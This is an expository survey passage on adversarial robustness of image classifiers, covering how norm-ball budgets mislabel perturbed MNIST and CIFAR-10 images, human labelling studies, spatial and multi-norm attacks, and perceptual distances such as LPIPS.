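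These pairs all come from the dataset, but an attacker can make images that are not in it. Tramèr and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition. They call a distance aligned with the labelling oracle if every image is closer to all images with the same true label than to any image with a different one.

Suppose people start to read an MNIST 3 as an 8 when faint strokes of brightness 0.4 close its left side. That image is 0.4 from the original. Shifting the original 3 sideways by one pixel leaves it a 3, but moves it about 1.0 away, because pixels at the edges of the ink switch between black and white. A classifier that is robust at ε = 0.3 may misclassify the shifted 3. One that is robust at ε = 0.4 must call the 8 a 3, and may still misclassify the shifted 3. Raising ε enough to include the shifted 3 doesn't help, because a ball that large contains almost every valid image.

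Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label. If ε is smaller than ε*(x), a classifier that is robust in the ball may still be too sensitive to larger changes that leave the true label the same. If ε is larger than ε*(x), a classifier that is right about x and robust in the ball also gives x's label to images whose true label is different, which are called invariance adversarial examples. Since ε*(x) differs between images, one ε for a whole dataset can be too small for some images and too large for others.

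A distance perfectly aligned with the true labels would avoid the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as classifying the images. With such a distance, we could store one labelled image per class and give any new image the label of the nearest stored one, and that label would always be right. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives us an aligned distance, which is 0 between two images with the same label and 1 otherwise.

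Photographs and other norms have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph in which a pineapple has replaced a goldfinch, a change with a Euclidean norm of 19. They also show random noise of the same norm, which they call imperceptible. Covering a small object takes only a small Euclidean change, so any dataset with small objects has such cases. For the infinity norm, they cite earlier work in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class.

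A single classifier can be too sensitive on some inputs and too invariant on others. Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrate this on the problem of telling apart two concentric spheres, of radii 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. Their classifier ignores ten of the coordinates but still classifies nearly all random points correctly. An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one, a distance of about 0.7, by increasing only the ignored coordinates. This changes the true label but not the classifier's answer. On the outer sphere, the attacker can shift length from the coordinates the classifier uses into the ignored ones. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the classifier now places it on the inner one. Testing for only one kind of error would miss the errors on one of the spheres.

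### Digits that change within the budget

Tramèr and colleagues tested how often the true label changes within the ball on MNIST. Their program started from a test digit and searched the training set for a similar image of a different digit. It could rotate the candidates by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, shear them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%. For the infinity norm, it searched only for target digits that had given convincing results, such as a 7 or a 4 for an original 1. It then moved each pixel of the original towards the target by at most ε. At ε = 0.3, a black pixel rises to 0.3 where the target has ink, and a white pixel falls to 0.7 where the target has background.

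The program made 100 images for each budget without using any classifier, so the same images could test many networks without new human labels, which are expensive. One of the researchers also altered 50 randomly chosen test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit on each pixel.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An altered image counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a label other than the original. Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

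| Budget | Automated images with a new label | Handmade images with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

These rates are minimums, since a better search might have found a relabelled digit where this one failed. At ε = 0.4, the program clearly missed many. At ε = 0.3, the commonly used budget, working by hand helped little, which suggests that most digits are hard to change within that limit. Contrast probably explains part of this difference, because an attacker can fade an unwanted stroke to within 0.2 of its background at ε = 0.4 but only to within 0.4 at ε = 0.3.

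Tramèr and colleagues also checked whether classifiers agreed with the new labels. The table covers only the automatically generated images that people had relabelled. Binary-ABS is a robust classifier that first turns every pixel black or white.

| Classifier | Usual robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with people, images at 0.3 | Agreement with people, images at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 51% |
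| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 16% |

The undefended network did best. There were only about 21 relabelled images at 0.3, so its 33% amounts to seven images, but the robust networks got none of them right. They could hardly have done otherwise. If a network is right about the original 3 and robust throughout the ball, it must also answer "3" for the picture that people now read as an 8. The important finding is that such pictures exist, and the poor scores of robust networks follow almost automatically. (The last entry is not a failure within the adversarially trained network's own limit, because its training covered only changes up to 0.3.)

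The clearest case is a network that other researchers had certified at ε = 0.4, proving that it gives the correct label throughout the ball for 87% of MNIST test digits. On the 100 automated images at that budget, including those that people had not relabelled, the network gave the original label 96% of the time. Its label matched the human label on 63% of them according to the paper's results section, or 60% according to the introduction. On the 50 handmade images, its label matched the human label 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

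People had relabelled 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones. A network that always kept its original answer could therefore agree with them on at most 63% and 12%, respectively, which are the figures in the results section. The proof that the network's answer stays the same is correct, but the assumption that the correct answer also stays the same is false.

In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) confirmed the pattern and tried to remove it through training. They tested two networks of the same design on the handmade images of Tramèr and colleagues. The ordinary network agreed with people on 80.0% of the images, and the adversarially trained one on 57.9%.

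Rauter and colleagues then trained a network on both kinds of adversarial example at once. They found that the automated method did not label its own images reliably, so they labelled each of 500 images with the most common answer from ten people. This network agreed with people on 71% of the handmade images, 13 points more than the network with standard adversarial training, but its robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 was lower, at 79% compared with 88.9%.

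### Why overly robust classifiers still score well

The certified network did well on the test set even though it ignores such large changes. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of images in MNIST. Its digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so pictures with half-faded strokes may never occur in it. A classifier can therefore give every image in a large ball the same label without misclassifying any training example.

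To do well on new digits, the classifier also needs features that predict the label in the dataset and that an attacker can't reverse within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues call such features overly robust if people don't rely on them. One example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. It helps to identify 8s in MNIST, and an attacker with a budget of 0.4 can't push a black pixel above 0.5 or a white one below it. But the amount of ink presumably has very little to do with whether a figure is an 8, since people can draw one with a thick or a thin pen. Overly robust features have the opposite fault to the features Ilyas and colleagues had described, which are useful but too easy to reverse.

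A simple constructed problem shows how far this can go. Suppose each input has a first value of +0.5 or −0.5, whose sign is the true label, and a second value of +1 or −1. In the world at large, the second value matches the label barely more often than chance. In the cleaned-up dataset that researchers use, it matches 95% of the time. (Tramèr and colleagues also include many weak, noisy values, which make an ordinary classifier too sensitive.)

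A classifier that uses only the second value is 95% accurate on this dataset. It keeps that accuracy even if an attacker can change each value by up to 0.99, because +1 stays positive and −1 stays negative. But changing the first value by only slightly more than 0.5 reverses the true label without changing the prediction. By the usual measure, the classifier's robust accuracy is 95%, while its worst-case agreement with the true labels is 0%.

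People who know that a feature is irrelevant can vary it in the training data so that it no longer predicts the label. Tramèr and colleagues did something similar by slightly rotating and shifting digits before attacking them during training. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the relabelled images. Networks trained this way with large budgets still did worse than an undefended network, so varying the data reduced the excessive invariance but did not eliminate it.

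### Photographs at 8/255

Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust to large changes. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is about a tenth of the one for MNIST, so their results don't carry over directly.

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reports an early test with both datasets. The images were unaltered, altered by standard attacks, or altered within the same limits to mislead people as well as a network. Each of the 399 people recruited online labelled only one of these kinds, so that nobody could recognise an altered picture from its original. Changing about 4% of the pixels in a digit, with no limit on how much each could change, reduced people's accuracy to 3%. Tramèr and colleagues report that, for the infinity norm on CIFAR-10, the changes that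 reliably misled people had a size of 25/255, about three times the usual budget.

Bartoldson and colleagues studied the usual budget of 8/255, at which AutoAttack had fooled their best CIFAR-10 network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of those images and marked their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the originals. On average, their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals.

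An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. The invalid images make up 28% of the network's failures and about 7% of the whole test set. If people would also label correctly the 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the plateau that the team's scaling law predicts.

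Only some of the invalid images have a new label. For 39% of them, or about 280, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive. The rest are ambiguous, with no clearly visible object, so the label changed in the strict sense for only about 3% of the test set. On deceptive images the network changed its answer along with the people, but the benchmark counts this as an error. These images would be invariance adversarial examples only for a network that kept its original answer, which this one did not.

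The study's main weakness is that all three raters belonged to the research team and were told that the pictures were perturbed. CIFAR-10 photographs are also tiny, and people made mistakes on the originals too, so some invalid images may have been hard to recognise before the attack. But the rule was generous, since one confident correct answer made an image valid. The raters also saw only the images that had fooled the network. The study did not search the balls around the other 7,371 for pictures with a changed label, so 727 could be too low as well as too high.

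The same thing may happen during training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse after the ten-step attack they use to train their networks. To people, it could be a horse or a dog, but the training program still labels it "horse". They present this as a preliminary finding and don't estimate how many training images are affected.

At a lecture in November 2024, Fort informally showed the audience two pictures that had fooled the multi-resolution ensemble at 8/255 and asked them to label each from a short list of classes. Most people labelled an altered picture of a house "road", as the ensemble had, and an altered picture of the sea "mountain".

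Two pictures can't show how common such cases are, and a short list of answers can create agreement. People might call a blurry grey shape a mountain if little else on the list fits. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that people and networks agreed only weakly on adversarial images. Much of the agreement came from educated guesses based on superficial features, such as colour, and it fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers. The study by Bartoldson and colleagues is less open to this objection because people could choose any of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

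### Perturbations that sway people

A perturbation can influence people without changing the label they settle on. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of random patterns. Participants chose between two classes, such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers had altered some pictures by 32/255 so that ten ordinary networks would give the wrong answer. As a control, they turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept those changes the same size but removed nearly all of their effect on networks.

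People made more mistakes with the adversarial pattern than with the upside-down one, so lower image quality alone did not explain the effect. In a second test, neither of the two answers was right. For instance, people had to choose between cat and dog for an airplane altered by 40/255 so that the networks would classify it as a dog. They chose the attack's target class more often than chance.

Elsayed and colleagues conclude that their images fooled people rather than changed the true class, because viewers with unlimited time generally still gave the original label. In effect, they define the true label as the one people give when they have plenty of time. That definition doesn't rule out a changed label in the deceptive images of Bartoldson and colleagues, whose raters had no time limit. If careful viewers call an altered photograph of a horse a dog, its label has changed if human judgement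 defines the label, as it does in standard robustness tests, but not if the photographed object does.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit and used changes of 2/255 to 16/255. Participants saw two almost identical versions of a picture and chose the one that looked more like a given class. For example, they might choose which of two versions of an omelette picture looked more like a cat. In one experiment with nearly 400 people, participants chose the version that the attack favoured 52% of the time at 2/255, where guessing would give 50%. A network not used to make the changes chose that version 85.3% of the time.

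The effect is reliable but far too small to change a label. People asked to name what was in a single picture made few errors even at 16/255. In a version of the cat-and-dog test at 32/255 with no time limit, people were wrong 13.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% when the changes were flipped upside down.

### What changes when the attacked network is robust

The attacks on people by Elsayed, Veerabadran and their colleagues mostly used ordinary networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared attacks made with ordinary and adversarially trained networks of the same design. They showed people each picture for 200 milliseconds and offered nine answers, including "dog", "frog" and "insect". At a Euclidean budget of 30, changes made to fool the ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers, but changes made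 to fool an adversarially trained network led people to choose a class other than the original about 90% of the time.

The researchers could also steer people towards a chosen class, which participants reported 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Blending the picture with a real photograph of that class, within the same budget, had almost no effect. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the result did not depend on very brief viewing. People typically needed about twice as large a change as a second robust network did for the same effect.

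These changes were much larger than those in a standard infinity-norm attack on ImageNet. Spread evenly over the picture, a Euclidean change of 30 is about 20 brightness levels per value, and some values could change by more. No image in the ball at 4/255 is farther than 6.1 from the original. The experiment therefore doesn't show that labels change inside that ball, but it does show how much the choice of network matters in the search for such images.

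The choice of network matters because an attack on a robust network cannot rely on faint patterns and has to change visible content, such as the outline of an animal or the texture of its coat. Attacks on ordinary and robust networks search the same ball, so it may contain images whose true label has changed even if all the images that fool an ordinary network keep theirs.

As classifiers become more robust, a larger share of their failures involves images that people would also get wrong. A CIFAR-10 network with 0% robust accuracy fails on every test image, and attacks can usually fool it with noise. For the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, more than a quarter of the failures were invalid images. A network that failed only on invalid images would still score well below 100% on the standard test.

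### Would a smaller ε solve the problem?

A smaller ε removes some relabelled images from the ball. At 1/255, people in the experiment by Redgrave and Czajka almost always missed the changes, so they would have had no reason to label the images differently. On MNIST, lowering ε from 0.4 to 0.3 reduced the success rate of handmade images from 88% to 26%. If the only aim is to keep the copied labels correct, testers can lower ε until relabelled images become rare.

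However, a smaller ε makes the test less demanding. A classifier that passes at 1/255 may fail at 4/255 on a picture that everyone still calls a cat. A single ε for all images has to be small enough for those with the smallest ε*(x). A digit already halfway between a 4 and a 9 may need only a faint extra stroke to change its label, while a clear 0 can change much more and still be a 0. A budget small enough to preserve the first digit's label barely tests a classifier on the second.

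Lowering the training budget may also fail to prevent excessive invariance. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4 and tested them on the digits that people had relabelled. Agreement with the human labels fell as the training budget rose. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one, although the test images contained changes of 0.3 or 0.4, far larger than those budgets.

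The invariance from adversarial training extends beyond the training budget, but the robustness hardly does. A network trained at 0.3 had a robust accuracy of 92% at that budget but only 7% at 0.4. Yet a network trained at 0.2 was more likely than an undefended one to miss a change of label at 0.3 or above. This may be because a network that learns to ignore very faint strokes also gives less weight to slightly stronger ones. An attacker who controls the exact pattern can still fool it, but a person's plain grey stroke may not change its answer.

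Tramèr and colleagues only suspect that CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist changes of 32/255 are overly invariant, since changes that large can turn one class into another. There is less cause for concern at 8/255, where 1,902 of the 2,629 images that fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' network still showed their original subject. The network's main fault at this budget is therefore still that it is too sensitive. A smaller budget would probably produce fewer invalid images, but the team did not repeat the count at one.

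### Large changes that a network ignores

Robust training is not the only cause of excessive invariance. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual search for a small change that alters the model's answer. Its program looks for a change of at least a given Euclidean size that leaves the answer the same. At each step it lowers the loss for the correct label, and if the picture gets too close to the original, it pushes the picture away.

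For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this produced colourful noise that the network still labelled correctly with almost 100% confidence. Five people labelled some of the pictures in a pilot study:

| Euclidean size of the change | Correct answers from people | Correct answers from the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 100% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 100% |
| 5 | 63% | 100% |
| 8 | 37% | 100% |
| 12 | 9% | 100% |
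| 16 | 8% | 100% |

Each human figure rests on only 12 to 40 answers, so only the overall decline is clear. People did about as badly on pictures with random noise of the same size, so the attack found noise that preserves one network's answer rather than a pattern that is especially confusing to people. A second network, not used in the attack, got only about half of the pictures right at a size of 16. The attack worked just as well on an adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy, which kept its answer on every altered picture at the largest size tested.

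At the largest perturbation sizes, people mostly chose "cannot tell". The pictures had lost their label without gaining a new one, so they don't meet Tramèr and colleagues' definition of an invariance adversarial example. They are also far outside the usual ball, whose corners at 8/255 are 1.74 from the original. At a distance of 2.5, people still recognised the pictures about as well as the originals.

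## Which harmless changes fall outside the ball?

Many changes that people barely notice move an image far outside the ball. If we brighten every pixel of a photograph by 0.1, people see the same scene, slightly brighter. The infinity norm of that change is 25.5/255, more than three times the CIFAR-10 budget. If a picture contains a sharp edge between black and white, moving it sideways by one pixel can produce a change with the maximum norm of 255/255, as with the shifted MNIST 3.

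The cost of a shift depends on the sharpest edge in the picture. A smooth gradient from black to white across 32 pixels rises by about 8 levels per pixel, so moving it by one pixel costs only about 8/255. Blur and fog also cost most where the contrast is strongest:

| Change | Largest change to a pixel value | Multiple of the 8/255 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Brightening everything by 0.1 | 25.5 levels | 3.2 |
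| Mixing in 20% white, like thin fog, at a black pixel | 51 levels | 6.4 |
| Averaging each pixel with its left and right neighbours, at a black-white edge | 85 levels | 10.6 |
| Moving a black-white edge by one pixel | 255 levels | 31.9 |

A larger ε would bring some of these changes into the ball, along with images whose true label has changed. On CIFAR-10, changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people, and including the brightened photograph requires a slightly larger ε than that. The Euclidean norm has the same problem. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 changes it by about 5.5 in that norm, eleven times the usual budget of 0.5.

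### Small rotations and shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues tested classifiers on images rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to about 10% of their width, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for their ImageNet photographs. For each image, they tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. They counted the classifier as correct on an image only if it got every combination right.

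| Classifier | Clean accuracy | One random combination | Worst of 775 | Worst shift alone | Worst rotation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31% | 94.23% | 26.02% | 89.80% | 70.98% |
| MNIST, infinity-norm-trained | 98.65% | 88.02% | 1.20% | 34.13% | 72.03% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% | 66.17% | 24.71% |
| CIFAR-10, infinity-norm-trained | 80.21% | 58.33% | 6.02% | 59.02% | 20.98% |
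| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% | 60.42% | 44.98% |

On CIFAR-10, infinity-norm training made little difference to accuracy under shifts and rotations. The ordinary network and the robust network, which had this training, both kept a little over 70% of their clean accuracy under the worst shifts and about a quarter of it under the worst rotations. On MNIST, the worst shifts reduced the robust network's accuracy far more than the ordinary network's.

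Rotating or shifting an image can fool a network even when no part of the image leaves the frame. Engstrom and colleagues repeated their test with the images on a larger black canvas, where nothing gets cut off, because cropping could have explained some of the errors. The accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network trained on such images still fell from 91.81% to 6.55%.

An attacker can find more of these errors by trying random transformations than by following the gradient, because the loss has many small peaks where gradient search gets stuck. Picking the worst of ten random transformations reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 20.13%, while gradient search left it at 62.69%. A single random transformation lowered accuracy by about 32 points, so this weakness could also cause errors when nobody is attacking.

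An attacker can also add an infinity-norm change to a rotated and shifted image. Together, the two kinds of change reduce accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that they exploit different weaknesses.

Training can help if the developers know which changes to expect. The researchers trained networks on the worst of ten random transformations of each image. At test time, they took the network's most common answer over several random transformations. Together, these steps raised accuracy under the full search to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

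### Attacks in other norms

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested 30 robust networks in several norms, using 1,000 images per test. They ran both AutoAttack and their own set of attacks. The table gives the lower of the two resulting accuracies for six of the CIFAR-10 networks:

| Trained to resist | Infinity norm, 8/255 | Euclidean norm, 0.5 | L1 norm, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
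| Infinity norm, among the best in the study | 67.8% | 70.3% | 10.4% |
| Infinity norm, ResNet-18 | 57.4% | 65.3% | 4.4% |
| Euclidean norm, ResNet-18 | 44.0% | 77.1% | 43.1% |
| L1 norm | 35.5% | 62.2% | 51.7% |
| All three norms | 35.5% | 58.9% | 40.3% |
| L0 measure | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.2% |

The robustness from infinity-norm training transfers well to the Euclidean budget but poorly to the L1 budget. A Euclidean change of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image stays well inside the infinity-norm ball. An L1 budget of 12 lets an attacker turn four black pixels white, a kind of change the network never encounters in infinity-norm training.

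The two ResNet-18 networks come from the same research team. The one trained for the Euclidean norm scores 13 points lower than the other in the infinity norm but 39 points higher in the L1 norm. It also scores higher in every column than the network trained for all three norms. This does not show that Euclidean training is better, because the network trained for all three norms uses a method from 2019 and differs from the Euclidean one in other ways.

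Networks with similar accuracy under infinity-norm attacks can differ widely under other attacks. Two ImageNet networks, both trained for the infinity norm, had 45.2% and 46.0% accuracy at an infinity-norm budget of 4/255. At an L1 budget of 40, one had 8.1% accuracy and the other 36.0%.

Scionis and colleagues rank the networks in L0 by their accuracy over a range of budgets. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first of 20 in the infinity norm ranked 13th in L0, 14th in L1 and 16th in the Euclidean norm. The two networks trained for L0 ranked near the top in L0 and near the bottom in the other norms.

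### A problem in which two norms conflict

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove that on some problems no classifier can resist both infinity-norm and L1 attacks. They reuse the example of Tsipras and colleagues, in which each input has one reliable value and 10,000 weak ones. In class A, the reliable value is usually +1 and the weak values average 0.03; in class B, the signs are reversed.

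As before, the first attacker can shift every value by 0.06. It lowers all the weak values of a class A input by that amount, so the input keeps the reliable value of an A but has the weak values of a B.

The second attacker has an L1 budget of 2. This attacker takes an input from class B and reverses the sign of the reliable value, which uses the whole budget. The result again has the reliable value of an A and the weak values of a B.

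These two kinds of altered input follow the same distribution but have different correct labels, so no classifier can tell them apart. The same holds with the classes swapped. If the classes are equally common, a classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to 100%. A classifier that uses only the reliable value gets 95% against the first attacker and 5% against the second. One that uses only the weak values gets about 0.1% and 99.9%.

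Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for rotations and shifts. They arrange the values in a grid, like pixels. A shift of up to 3 pixels in each direction can move the reliable value to any of 49 places, hiding it among the weak ones. A classifier can resist these shifts by ignoring those places, but it then depends on weak values that an infinity-norm attacker can reverse.

They stress that such problems are much simpler than photographs, and the conflict was far milder on CIFAR-10. With budgets of 4/255 in the infinity norm and about 7.8 in the L1 norm, ordinary training gave 0% accuracy under either attack. A network trained for the infinity norm kept 16.4% accuracy under the L1 attack, and one trained for L1 kept 53.4% under the infinity-norm attack. Training for one norm therefore helped with the other, though much less than training for it directly.

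On MNIST, infinity-norm training did almost nothing for the other norms. A network trained at ε = 0.3 kept 91.1% accuracy in that norm but only 12.1% under L1 attacks and 11.3% under Euclidean ones, close to the 12.4% and 8.5% of an undefended network. Tramèr and Boneh traced this to the network's first layer, which had learned to compute

ReLU(α(x − 0.3))

for some positive constant α. This is 0 for every pixel value x up to 0.3. An attacker who may raise black pixels by at most 0.3 therefore cannot activate these units, but one who may change a few pixels by more can.

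Gradient attacks can miss this weakness because the same threshold keeps the output flat until a pixel passes 0.3. Gradient attacks alone suggested that accuracy was at least 66.9% in the L1 norm and 78.1% in the Euclidean norm, but attacks that use no gradients showed that it was lower.

### Training for several norms at once

The obvious remedy is to train on several kinds of attack. Tramèr and Boneh tried two methods, training on whichever attacked version of an image had the highest loss and training on all the versions together. They measured union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every kind of attack.

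On CIFAR-10, the first method reached a union accuracy of 61.1% for the infinity and L1 norms. Networks trained for one norm each had reached 71.0% and 66.2%, so a single network could have scored 66.2% if the norms didn't conflict. The loss was larger on MNIST, where the best union accuracy for three norms was 52.4%, compared with at least 71.8% for networks trained for one norm each. Gradient masking caused part of this loss, because these networks had also learned thresholds. The method also needs more computation for each added kind of attack.

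Union accuracy still covers only attackers who pick one kind of change per image. Tramèr and Boneh also let the attacker divide the budget, for example by using half of the allowed rotation and half of the allowed pixel change. This attack lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained on both kinds from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing infinity-norm and L1 changes lowered another network's accuracy by only about 3 points, which fits their proof that such mixing gives no advantage against a linear classifier.

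Later methods have improved on these results only slightly. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) introduced MSD, which runs a single attack and at each step chooses the norm whose step raises the loss most. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses a network that chooses among several specialised parts for each image. Its union accuracy for three norms is 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.21% for MSD, and 39.65% on a 100-class version of ImageNet, compared with 35.84% for MSD.

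Union accuracies from different papers are hard to compare because each depends on several budgets. *S2O* (2026), for instance, tests CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, and at 8/255 with a Euclidean budget of 1.5. Adding more kinds of attack lowers union accuracy. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a benchmark of 16 networks and nine kinds of attack in which accuracy under the worst attack was below that of random guessing.

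### Many small changes or a few large ones

An L1 budget lets the attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether attacks need this freedom by also capping the change to each value. In all 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary network they tried, the attack kept at least 95% of its success with a cap of 32/255 or less.

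Some L1 attacks stay inside the usual infinity-norm ball. On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, one attack with an L1 budget of 20 succeeded on 89.03% of the images with no cap on the change to each pixel value, and on 84.99% with a cap of 4/255. For ordinary networks, infinity-norm tests therefore measure largely the same weakness that L1 attacks exploit.

Against networks trained for the infinity norm, however, the same attack fell below 95% of its uncapped success at every cap tested, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. One would expect this if training had removed the weakness to many small changes but not to a few large ones. But a second attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success with a cap of 64/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. That comparison is less reliable because the capped and uncapped versions of the second attack also enforced the L1 budget differently.

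A patch attack concentrates the change even more, because the attacker can repaint one small area completely. A patch of 4 by 4 pixels on a CIFAR-10 image covers 48 values, and each can change by up to 255 levels. The L1 results give little reason to expect infinity-norm training to help against patches, but they are not conclusive, because a patch is confined to one area while an L1 attacker can choose pixels anywhere. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested patches together with natural noise. Networks that compare distant parts of an image through attention held up better than convolutional ones, which combine neighbouring pixels, but not well enough for real use.

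### Does infinity-norm training help with blur and fog?

Infinity-norm training can still help with some changes outside the ball. The Euclidean results and some results on ordinary image damage support this. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training made networks more accurate on noisy and blurred images but less accurate on images with fog or low contrast.

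They explain this by the scale of the patterns a network uses. Adversarial training makes the network rely less on fine detail, so it loses less accuracy when noise covers that detail or blur removes it. Fog changes brightness smoothly over large areas, which disturbs the coarse patterns the network now depends on. JPEG compression mostly discards fine detail, so by this explanation adversarial training should help with it.

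A network that does better on ordinary blur can still be vulnerable to blur that an attacker has designed. In *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples*, Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2020) limited their attack by the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values of the change when it is treated as a matrix. This limit favours changes built from a few simple row-and-column patterns. The altered pictures look blurred, and a viewer could mistake them for ordinary poor-quality images. Kazemi and colleagues point out that a certificate for the usual norms may offer little protection against such changes.

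Infinity-norm training helps most with faint changes spread over the whole image, and with noise and blur. It helps much less with large changes to a few pixels, and does little for rotations. It can make a network worse at handling shifts, fog and low contrast.

How well robustness carries over also depends on the network. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) took 40 networks pretrained on other images and trained them further with an infinity-norm budget of 4/255. It tested them on three norms and 11 kinds of image damage, including snow, blur and JPEG compression. Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often did best. The paper also cites evidence that, for networks trained from scratch, robustness to artificial damage is a poor predictor of robustness to natural differences between photographs, unless the tests include many kinds of damage.

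## What could replace the infinity-norm ball?

A better set of allowed changes would exclude those that alter an image's true label and include harmless ones such as a one-pixel shift. Researchers have tried to build such a set from neural networks, training data and human judgements. Tramèr and colleagues proved that no distance can get every case right unless it also solves the classification problem.

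### A perfect distance would be a perfect classifier

With a distance aligned with the true labels, one stored image per class is enough to classify any new image. A new picture of a cat shares its label only with the stored cat, so the stored cat must be the closest, even if an attacker made the new picture.

Tramèr and colleagues use a perfect classifier to build an aligned distance, which is 0 between two images with the same label and 1 otherwise. This distance makes a strange robustness test, because the ball of radius 0.5 around one picture of a cat contains every picture of a cat, and a classifier passes only if it labels them all correctly.

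The proof also bounds the error for distances that are only nearly aligned. Suppose there are ten classes, and the stored image for each wrong class is closer than the stored image for the right class 1% of the time. The nearest-neighbour rule makes nine such comparisons, so it is wrong at most 9% of the time. If those rates held even for images chosen by an attacker, the rule would be at least 91% accurate under attack, compared with about 75% for the best CIFAR-10 classifiers.

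However, the rule compares x with stored images that may look nothing like it. In a robustness test, the tester already knows x's label and only has to decide which images near x keep it. The proof doesn't rule out a distance that works well near each test image and badly elsewhere.

### Distances computed by a neural network

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the infinity norm with the LPIPS similarity score. Their version works as follows:

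1. Run both images through a network, such as AlexNet, and record the activations of each layer.
2. At each position in a layer, rescale the list of activations to length 1.
3. Divide each layer's values by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Take the Euclidean distance between the two resulting lists.

One study compared LPIPS distance with human perception using about 14,000 judgements of 2,800 image pairs. Participants saw an original and an attacked image for one second each, with a short blank in between, and said whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. This strong correlation is between averages, so it doesn't show that LPIPS matches human perception of individual images. The task also measured only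 whether people notice a change, so a visible change that doesn't affect the correct label can still fall outside the set of allowed images.

Attacks are harder to run within an LPIPS limit than within a box. The allowed set has an irregular shape, and clipping pixel values doesn't bring an image back into it. The strongest attack in the paper, called LPA, therefore looks for the altered image x′ that maximises

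classification loss − λ · max(0, LPIPS(x, x′) − ε)

The penalty is 0 within the limit and grows outside it. The program adjusts λ until it finds an adversarial example within the limit.

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained networks on a faster version of this attack. They tested them on four others, which limit the infinity norm, limit the Euclidean norm, bend the image slightly, or recolour it. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

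| Training | Clean accuracy | Infinity norm, 8/255 | All four attacks | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity norm | 86.8% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst of the four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| LPIPS, using AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

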